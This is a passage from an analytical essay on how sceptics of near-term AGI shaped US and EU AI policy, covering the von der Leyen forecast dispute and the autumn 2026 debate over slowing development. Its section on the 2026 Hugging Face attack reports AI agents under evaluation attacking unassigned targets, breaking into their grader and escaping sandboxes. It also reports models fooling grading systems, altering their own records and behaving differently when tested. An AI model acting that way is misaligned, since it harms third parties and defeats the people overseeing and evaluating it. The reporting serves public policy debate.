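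He also defended the administration's campaign against state laws. He wanted Congress to replace them with a single national framework, and said that an executive order gave the administration tools to resist "onerous" state laws until then. He cited California's SB 1047 as an example of what states might do, claiming that it would have made open models illegal in practice because company heads would have faced personal criminal liability. The claim was wrong about the bill that reached Newsom, which no longer contained criminal penalties and would not have affected most open models. Two years after the veto, an exaggerated version of the open-source advocates' case was still part of the argument for federal policy.

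### China, chips and AGI

Rivalry with China explains the administration's early policy better than doubts about AGI do. Krishnan gave it as the reason, and it fits the timing, because Trump revoked Biden's order months before Sacks and Krishnan said that events had refuted the doomers. Mowshowitz argued similarly in August 2025 that GPT-5 was only the latest talking point for people who had already decided what to do.

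However, his argument that Sacks had been saying the same things since joining the administration rules out GPT-5 as the cause, but not scepticism. Doubts about AGI may have mattered most in chip policy. Sacks vocally supported loosening export controls on advanced chips to China. If AGI were a few years away, it would make little sense for a country racing to build it to sell a rival the necessary hardware. The policy makes much more sense for somebody who thinks AGI is remote and wants China and everyone else to depend on American suppliers. Mowshowitz complained that Sacks talked about the race purely in terms of market share.

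The policy would also have suited Nvidia, which sells the chips. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* summarises a discussion of the concern that Nvidia had too much influence over the White House's rhetoric and plans. This is a critic's suspicion, not evidence of who persuaded whom, but it suggests why an official might find scepticism about AGI convenient.

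Public opinion is a weaker explanation, at least for the turn in 2026. Opposition to data centres was growing, and NTD cites an estimate that it had blocked or delayed $152 billion of possible investment in 2025. An administration that wanted to calm it would have addressed electricity bills or water. Trump's June order dealt with software vulnerabilities, and the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) names the arrival of highly capable frontier models as the catalyst.

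Sacks continued to oppose AI regulation, but his arguments changed. In August 2025 he was encouraged that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought showed that none would pull far ahead. On 17 July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of models that write code for websites, he called the result "concerning" and warned that America was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). By his earlier reasoning, American companies could be expected to overtake it again. A month later he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

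## The scientists' letter to Ursula von der Leyen, November 2025

In November 2025, scientists wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to object to a single forecast she had made in May, that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The Commission proposes the EU's laws and budget, so a careless forecast from its president could have large consequences. The scientists were outsiders in Brussels, unlike the sceptics of near-term AGI who worked inside the White House.

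### The speech

On 20 May 2025, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, von der Leyen (2025) argued that the EU's next seven-year budget had to be more flexible. She complained that the EU had committed 90 per cent of the current budget from the start, based on how the world looked in 2019 and 2020. AI was one of her examples of what the planners had failed to foresee. During the negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", she said, but "now we expect this to happen already next year", before moving on to storms and floods.

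Von der Leyen's argument for a flexible budget did not depend on the forecast. In the next sentence she said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget in 2034. Uncertainty about whether human-level reasoning might come in 2027 or 2050 is a better reason for flexibility than a date one year away, because planners who know what is coming can set money aside for it.

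Von der Leyen also did not say who "we" were or what she meant by human reasoning. The dates 2050 and 2026 are comparable only if they refer to the same achievement. If the older date came from a forecast of AI that could do everything people can, and the newer one from a remark about mathematics or programming, the comparison exaggerates how far expectations had moved.

### What the Commission disclosed

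The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind her forecast. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the ICCL waited about three months for an answer. The Commission said it had drawn on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia.

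The ICCL's letter later mentioned only the three executives and not Bengio, which made the Commission's sources look worse than they were, since Bengio is an academic who does not need investors to believe that AGI is close. But citing him gives little support for the 2026 date. When he wrote to the US Senate in December 2023, he expected AGI in a few years to a few decades, so 2026 was near the early end of his range. He may have shortened his estimate by 2025, but an official who relies on a range should still report all of it.

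The disclosure may also not reliably show where the forecast came from. The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU institutions. A Commission spokesperson replied that staff use AI in their daily work, but always with human oversight.

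The ICCL was worried about accuracy and transparency, but the link also raises the possibility that an official used a chatbot to look for supporting statements after the request arrived. In that case, von der Leyen's speechwriter could have had a different source, or none. Alternatively, the official might have been tracking down an article that the speechwriter had used. The disclosure is therefore good evidence of whom the Commission was willing to cite, but weaker evidence of who had persuaded its president.

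### The letter

The ICCL published the letter on 10 November. Its first 73 signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within four days, more than 200 people had signed. They worked in computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. The signatories included Kris Shrishak, the ICCL's AI specialist, and Abeba Birhane, who founded an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin.

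The AAAI survey from earlier that year is better evidence of what the field believed than the letter's two hundred signatures, because people who disagree with an open letter don't sign it. Most researchers in the survey doubted that scaling up current methods would yield AGI. Neither the survey nor the letter established when AGI would arrive.

The signatories called the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' predictions "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They wrote that repeating such claims without independent checks damaged the EU's credibility on science and contributed to a speculative bubble. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* ("AI and great expectations", 2025), part of a Czech blog series, reprinted the letter's opening paragraphs. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported the signatories'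 warning that relying on executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate their companies.

They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. In its announcement, reposted as *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission to retract AI*, the ICCL added that AI was already causing discrimination and invading people's privacy, and accused her of promoting hype instead of dealing with these harms. Janet Haven had made a similar complaint to the US Senate in 2023.

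The letter makes a strong case that the forecast had weak sources. Huang sells the chips that companies buy to pursue AGI, and Altman and Amodei raise money from people who hope they will succeed. A regulator that is also a customer should check its suppliers' predictions about their own products before repeating them.

In November 2025 the forecast could still have proved accurate. The year it concerned had not begun, and a commercial motive does not make a prediction false. The executives also knew things that outsiders did not. OpenAI, for example, had tested its gold-medal mathematics model that summer without releasing it. The sensible response was to ask the companies for their evidence and have independent researchers test it.

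The signatories complained that the executives had offered no "formal proof". That standard would rule out a forecast of 2050 as well as one of 2026. Nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive, so governments have to plan with unproven forecasts.

The complaint about credibility was better founded. *AI labour shocks*, a report on AI and jobs by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, quoted von der Leyen's words as a sign that AI's pace had surprised even senior policymakers. If the disclosure was right about her sources, she was largely repeating the companies' own prediction, which a reader could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

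### Whether any money or rules depended on it

A week after the letter appeared, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that speculation about AGI had already entered EU policy. Their main example was the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), adopted on 9 April, about six weeks before von der Leyen's speech. In it, the Commission said it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it described as "matching human capabilities", but it gave no date.

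It introduces the case for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training models. The EU was already setting up smaller centres called AI factories, which give researchers and companies access to public supercomputers with up to 25,000 advanced processors. A gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The Commission wanted up to five of them and hoped to raise €20 billion. Private partners would pay much of the cost, and public grants and guarantees would reduce their risk.

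Most of the argument for gigafactories does not depend on AGI arriving soon. The Commission also wanted Europe to compete in science and industry and to rely less on foreign suppliers, and a government that thought AGI was 50 years away could want the same. The Commission's more important assumption, which someone can also hold without expecting AGI soon, was that better models would keep needing far more computing power. This is why a gigafactory would need four times as many processors as the largest existing centre.

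Still, AGI was part of the official reasoning, and the Commission mentioned it again when calling for investment funds to help AI companies grow. If the uptake scale is applied to the AI companies' claims as well as the sceptics', the expectation of AGI reached the fourth level, as one of several reasons for a decision. The evidence that the executives were responsible is weak, because the disclosure was about a speech von der Leyen gave after the Commission had adopted the plan.

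Shrishak and Birhane also pointed out that the Commission expected to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI tool, and had paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. They added that the EU wanted to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres were already using 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity. These are reasons to ask whether the spending is worthwhile, but they don't show that it depended on a belief in AGI. Whether an office tool that helps staff draft documents is worth buying doesn't depend on what models can do in 2030.

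The pace of construction did not match the forecast either. The Brussels Times reported in *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* that a year into the plan, the EU had 19 AI factories, but the gigafactories were still being planned. The gigafactories could hardly help Europe build a model that approached human reasoning in 2026, so the investment made sense only for later years.

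The seven-year budget depended even less on the forecast. In July 2025, von der Leyen presented a €2 trillion proposal for 2028 to 2034 in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* and promised it would be more flexible. She had many other reasons to want flexibility, including the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The AI Act cannot have depended on her forecast, because the EU adopted it in June 2024, before the forecast was made.

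### The Commission's reply

A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). "We are saying that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested," the spokesperson said, adding that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

The spokesperson's reply softened the claim without retracting it. The spokesperson had a fair point about wording, because von der Leyen had said "approach" and some accounts of the dispute changed this. MLex's summary reported her as claiming that AI "would reach human-level reasoning", and Combs said her statement was about superintelligence, a word she had not used. But in May she had also said that "we expect this to happen already next year", which is a prediction about 2026. The spokesperson replaced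 that prediction with a remark about older forecasts, which was much easier to defend.

### What "approach human reasoning" would have to mean

The forecast was too vague to check, so waiting until the end of 2026 could not have settled the dispute. Von der Leyen did not say which tasks she meant, which people AI would be compared with, under what conditions, or how small a gap would count as approaching them.

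For example, the Commission could have asked independent examiners to write 300 new problems in law, medicine, engineering and household planning, and to keep them secret until December 2026. Experienced professionals and the best available model would then attempt them with the same time and reference material. The forecast would be correct if the model achieved at least 90 per cent of the professionals' score in every field. An average across the fields would not be enough, because a high score in engineering could hide a low one in household planning.

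Even that would test only short problems. Much human reasoning consists of realising, weeks into a project, that the original plan was wrong. To test this, the examiners could give people and models a month's work and count how often each finished it without help. The results might well differ from those on short problems, as the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted in their joint statement.

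Some cognitive scientists would object that a model could pass both tests without reasoning as people do. That matters much less for a budget than for a theory of the mind, because the people setting a budget have to plan for what AI can do, however it does it.

Von der Leyen's forecast was reasonable when she made it if it meant that AI would handle short problems, and Mythos's later skill at finding software flaws is consistent with that. A forecast that AI would do a month's unsupervised work in many fields was much bolder, and four names were not enough to support it.

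### Her later speeches

Von der Leyen's later arguments for AI policy mostly did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive. Shortly before the G7 meeting in Evian, the American government had made Anthropic block its newest models. At the meeting, on 17 June 2026, von der Leyen told an audience that included Amodei that Europeans should be able to use the best AI safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. When the Commission released a package on technological sovereignty, she said that Europe could not depend on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and energy grids, according to IAPP's *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*.

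In a video message to the Adopt AI Summit, von der Leyen came close to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor when she said the biggest obstacle would be how societies adapt, not the technology (Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) printed her remarks in Romanian). This is the third level of uptake, but there is little reason to attribute it to the sceptics. She wanted AI to be used in every region and sector, and someone who expected human-level AI within a year could also worry that society would be slow to adapt.

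Von der Leyen cited executives again in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, this time unnamed company heads who wanted to slow work on AI that improves itself. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). But she had not simply adopted the companies' optimism, since she also talked about creating "the value that AI has not yet delivered", according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026).

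Von der Leyen evidently still used AI executives as authorities after the scientists' letter. Her evidence was better than in May 2025, though, because she also cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from the environments meant to contain them. Outsiders can investigate such incidents, unlike an executive's expectations. A call to slow down is also less obviously a sales pitch than a promise of human-level AI, although Sacks would suspect an attempt at regulatory capture.

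The Commission now has a scientific panel as a source of the independent advice that the signatories requested. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists its experts and provides their declarations of interest for download. The panel did not result from the letter, since the AI Act had already provided for one. It may not share the signatories' doubts. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thinks AGI deserves serious planning even if it comes late, and Bengio is a member.

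## The dispute over slowing AI development, autumn 2026

The company heads whom von der Leyen cited in September 2026 wanted governments to help them slow AI development. Most sceptics of near-term AGI had spent three years opposing limits on AI models, and now had to argue against the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, who knew more than almost anyone about the newest models.

### The attack, a resignation and Amodei's call

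In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Kokotajlo put their number at about a thousand in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026). According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their work. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

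On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that reached 150 million views. Better-known people had given similar warnings for years with less effect. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to coverage of the Hugging Face attack and similar episodes, and to people's own experience with AI agents. On this account, the attack influenced policy by making an existing warning believable.

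Amodei published his essay four days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack, and the growing share of AI development that AI itself was doing. He proposed that:

- each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

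Amodei also conceded to the sceptics of 2023 that the pause that campaigners had wanted that year made little sense. He thought the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

The plan required government involvement because rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei said some kinds of coordination would require an antitrust exemption, according to Kahn. Altman told *Fortune* that he also favoured a coordinated slowdown and hinted that the companies were already discussing one.

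### Ng and the charge of a campaign

Ng told Bloomberg TV that the extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom (Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

Some of that week's events fit his account. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety regulation. Its final section was headed "Use the window", according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* in Malone News, a partisan newsletter that shares Ng's suspicions. OpenAI was clearly using the public alarm, but that doesn't mean OpenAI had caused it. Coxon was attacking his former employers shortly before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, which would be a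 strange time for the company to want such publicity. Constantin reports that her outlet, The Next Web, investigated the wave of warnings and found people imitating one another, not coordinating.

Malone News compares the companies to the American meatpackers of 1906. The big packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets. When Congress tightened the law, they fought mainly over who would pay. They got the Treasury to keep paying for the inspectors, while small competitors also had to meet the new requirements. This is a good example of how large firms can profit from regulation, but it gives less support to the claim that the danger is fiction, because bad meat was a real problem regardless of who gained from the inspections.

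The suspicion of regulatory capture applies best to the antitrust exemption, which would let a few leading companies agree on how quickly to improve their products. If the agreement also bound their smaller rivals, it could preserve the leading companies' advantage. A government could reduce that risk by setting the pace itself, or by limiting the exemption to safety measures and having outsiders monitor the talks. Officials who take Ng's warning seriously therefore have good reason to draft an exemption carefully, but they still have to decide whether a slowdown is needed.

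### LeCun and the leaky sandboxes

LeCun told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep an AI system away from the outside world. He also said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

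A better sandbox would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But the claim that the agents did what they were asked conflicts with Amodei's account, and Kokotajlo told senators that the agents knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks. LeCun may have meant that OpenAI told the agents to do well in an evaluation and they did so in a way nobody wanted. If so, OpenAI had failed to give them the goal it intended, one of the dangers Bengio described to the Senate in 2023.

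LeCun added that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If he is right, governments have a strong reason to impose security standards on the laboratories, whatever those governments think about the risk of extinction, because a company that can't build a secure sandbox should not be the only judge of its security.

He argued against a slowdown again on 12 October, at a discussion of industrial AI in Seoul (iNews24, 2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems were not clever enough to control humanity. He thought an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many different fields. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

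LeCun's comparison with jets supports his opponents' case as much as his own. Aircraft are safe partly because manufacturers have to satisfy a regulator before an airliner can carry passengers, and because investigators study every serious crash. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators who would report incidents was similar. LeCun's point about gradual progress is a reasonable answer to people who expect a superhuman AI to appear overnight, but a weaker one to people worried about a somewhat better version of July's swarm.

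### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, testified on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who in 2023 had preferred lawsuits to a new agency. Kokotajlo said that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and gave them about a 50 per cent chance of automating it by the end of 2028. He expected the companies to use swarms of AIs hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He said people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening.

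His testimony contains an answer to anyone who thinks that better engineering will be enough. Engineers can fix only the problems they notice, and Kokotajlo gave three reasons to expect that they would notice fewer:

- models increasingly know when somebody is testing them, so good behaviour in a test reveals less about how they will behave elsewhere;
- researchers have been able to follow much of a model's reasoning by reading the text it produces while working on a problem, but this is becoming less reliable;
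- models are becoming better than people at hacking, and some have already tried to fool grading systems and alter the records of what they did.

In Seoul, LeCun said that developers could adjust language models not to give dangerous answers. Kokotajlo had already told the senators that the agents in the July attack had apparently received some such training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. Such training may still make most models safer, but the attack suggests that a good score is not enough to rely on.

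He asked for much more transparency. OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate only one of several incidents, and had given it six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to use less computing power for AI research and more for customers and safety work. Citing recent estimates, he said OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their computing power for research and development, and suggested reducing that share to, for example, 10 per cent.

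A company that lowered research from half of its computing power to a tenth would cut the amount it uses for research by four-fifths. If its total computing power doubled every year, however, that amount would return to its original level in a little more than two years. The proposal would therefore reduce it only temporarily, and a government that wanted a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute cap.

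Kokotajlo also answered the charge of regulatory capture. He said that if companies really slowed down, people could tell that it was neither capture nor a pretence of safety, because progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would visibly slow. Such a slowdown would be good evidence that the companies meant what they said, but it would not rule out capture, because the two firms could still gain from rules that held everyone else back even more.

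By his test, the companies had not yet shown much. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic's share prospectus stated that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026).

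### Meta's case for superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed alarm about AI for very different reasons from LeCun's. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He was surprised that so many of those developing AI talked of doom. He argued that safety should come from a balance of power, and that letting a few institutions control the technology in the name of safety would be more dangerous. Sacks had made a similar argument a year earlier, but combined it with doubts about AGI. In mid-September Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

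His position was closer to Kokotajlo's than this suggests. He also called on all AI laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of making AI improve itself, according to a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta would lose less than its rivals from such a rule if it was already behind them in automating research. The proposal may still be a good one, because it would slow the part of AI development that worried Amodei most without slowing the spread of AI products.

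On 22 November Wang wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He thought that models were already intelligent enough to surpass people greatly in every field, but still lacked specialised know-how, experiments and what he called "plumbing". Narayanan and Kapoor had listed much the same obstacles but expected overcoming them to take decades, whereas Wang thought that what people did over the next year would have great consequences.

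Wang's optimism about AI's intelligence rested partly on its work in mathematics. The day before his post, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Raj (2026) noted in *Superintelligence is arriving* that other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Even a correct proof would be little evidence of how quickly AI can acquire the know-how that Wang admitted was missing.

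Still, Wang's post shows how far Meta's public position had moved. In 2023 LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told senators that the most powerful systems were quite far from human intelligence. Wang, its chief AI officer, now doubted that people could keep control of an AI that improved itself without limits, and said the industry should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He posted this on his own X account, so it is weaker evidence of company policy than a submission to Congress would be.

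### Who should write the rules

Marcus supported calls for regulation. On 29 September, the day technology executives met Trump at the White House, he said self-regulation was "not enough", according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). This was consistent with his 2023 advice to the Senate.

Some critics who distrust the companies reach a different conclusion from Ng's. Evan Greer, who directs the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, said the chief executives' warnings deserved attention but the executives should not be allowed to write the rules (Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*). She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts, researchers and the communities most affected. Ng feared that regulation would shield the biggest companies from start-ups, while Greer's concern was that it would be too weak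 to protect anyone from the companies. An official could guard against both risks by taking advice from people with no stake in the result, but a voluntary agreement with the largest firms would satisfy neither Ng nor Greer.

### What the Trump administration did

Trump rejected a slowdown almost immediately. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. Common Dreams reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that by this reasoning Congress could never oversee medicine, energy or aeroplanes.

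The administration then agreed to several measures that used the label "superintelligence". After a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported that, according to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

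Most of the sceptics got the policy they wanted, since the government imposed neither a slowdown nor a licensing system, but their arguments had less influence. Trump's main argument was that China might catch up if strict rules slowed American companies, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also played down the wider fears about AI, so the claim that those fears are overblown reached the third level of uptake, as his own view. He did not publicly argue that AGI is far off, which would have weakened his case because losing a race to China matters more if AGI is near.

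The sceptics' statements in autumn 2026 are unlikely to have caused the decision, because Trump had rejected guardrails before reports of Ng's interview appeared on 17 September and signed the accord before *Fortune* published LeCun's. He had also favoured light rules since January 2025. Earlier advice from Sacks and Krishnan may have mattered more, but both men had themselves relied heavily on the race with China as an argument.

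The new vocabulary is only weak evidence that officials had changed their minds about AGI. A hotline for AI incidents would have been useful after July even if AI never improved again, and the companies were already using the word "superintelligence". But a government that regarded the danger as science fiction would have had little reason to give the job to its intelligence chief. By October the government's public position was closest to that of Zuckerberg, who also expected superintelligence and opposed a general slowdown, though this does not show that he persuaded anyone.

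The administration negotiated the accord, its main safety measure, with the largest companies, despite the sceptics' warnings about regulatory capture. Because the accord is voluntary, it imposes no costs on start-ups, which was one of Ng's aims, but it also leaves each company free to withdraw. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom.

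### Congress in November and early December

According to Malone News, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 4 September, so the bill preceded both Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call. Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, those victories and public concern made Congress more likely to pass a safety law.

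On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for such a law to include risk assessments, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones, and the government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

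The risk assessments would cover models that a company trains and uses internally as well as those it sells. Amodei thus rejected the view that regulation should begin when a model becomes a product, which Ng and the French, German and Italian governments had defended in 2023. He could cite the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents did their damage during an evaluation.

According to InfoCom, he also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and would have left companies liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. Both details weaken the simplest version of the capture charge, because a company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant firms from lawsuits. The charge still has some merit, since small companies might find the tests and evaluators expensive.

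Anthropic's own measures were more modest than those Amodei wanted Congress to require. It planned to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of his proposed minimum. It also postponed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's idea of good practice was still "woefully inadequate". Casar wrote that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and repeated his call for a ban (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, *National Review*, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

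OpenAI's leaders, however, held views close to Amodei's. Hours after his essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Business Times, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

Amodei answered Trump's argument about China by calling for tighter export controls. He reasoned that if China cannot buy the best chips, American companies can be more careful without losing their lead. He backed three bills, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). The argument is sound if the controls work and the American lead is longer than the delay. Neither is certain, since chips can be smuggled and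 a Chinese model had already topped one coding ranking in July.

The day after Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia answered questions under oath from leaders of two House committees for nearly 12 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied, but had not said they were Nvidia's. Huang also testified that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony and had asked Nvidia to donate towards Trump's new ballroom, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). His testimony is firmer evidence of Nvidia's closeness to the administration than critics had in 2025, but it does not show that the company influenced Trump's decision against a slowdown.

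In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to add the export measures to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. Meeks planned more public hearings once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

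## How the claims made to officials have held up

By December 2026, officials could check what the sceptics had told them against more than three years of evidence. A fair check has to keep to what each person said, when they said it and which systems they meant. LeCun deserves the most attention because he made the fullest technical case and took it to the US Senate, the United Nations and a summit in New Delhi.

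### LeCun at the United Nations and in New Delhi

LeCun, then still at Meta, told the UN Security Council on 19 December 2024 that current AI systems did not understand the real world, had no persistent memory and "cannot really reason or plan" (verbatim record of the *9821st meeting*, 2024). He saw no evidence that "current forms of AI" posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He also thought free, open-source models would inevitably dominate.

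LeCun was just as sure that AI would one day surpass human intellect, but transcripts of his remarks differ on whether he said when. In the official record, he says that it will not happen tomorrow and that "probably over the next decade or two" superintelligent systems will do people's bidding. An automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, has a full stop after "two", so the phrase refers to when such systems will arrive. That reading makes more sense, because LeCun had no reason to put a time limit on human control. If it is right, he told the Security Council that AI would probably surpass human intellect between about 2034 and 2044.

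In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris meeting. LeCun had by then left Meta for his start-up, AMI, which later raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*). In his keynote on 18 February, he said that human-level AI was still years away and that LLMs were a dead end on the way to it (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). When an interviewer asked him the next day whether people would build the smartest mind in history within our lifetime, he answered "possibly not in mine" (transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, 2026). He added that researchers were getting close, but superintelligent systems within two years were "just not happening".

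The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), endorsed by 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The endorsers called the advent of AI an "inflection point" and supported wide adoption, open-source applications "where appropriate" and voluntary safety measures. The omission is poor evidence that the delegates doubted AGI, because the text also had to be acceptable to China and to the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement.

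### Why LeCun thinks language models fall short

LeCun's case starts with the claim in his keynote that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day is awake for about 63 million seconds in that time, so his figure implies about 1.6 megabytes of visual data a second. The child has read nothing but knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall. LeCun concludes that people learn much of what they know by watching and touching things, and that a system trained only on text misses that knowledge.

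LeCun next argues that video can't be predicted the way text can. An LLM chooses the next word from a finite vocabulary, so it can give every candidate a probability, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. If a camera turns towards an unseen corner of a room, a model that tries to predict every thread of the carpet will waste computation. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), converts what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary (Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*). Shown a glass sliding off a table, such a system should predict that the glass will break, but not where each splinter will land.

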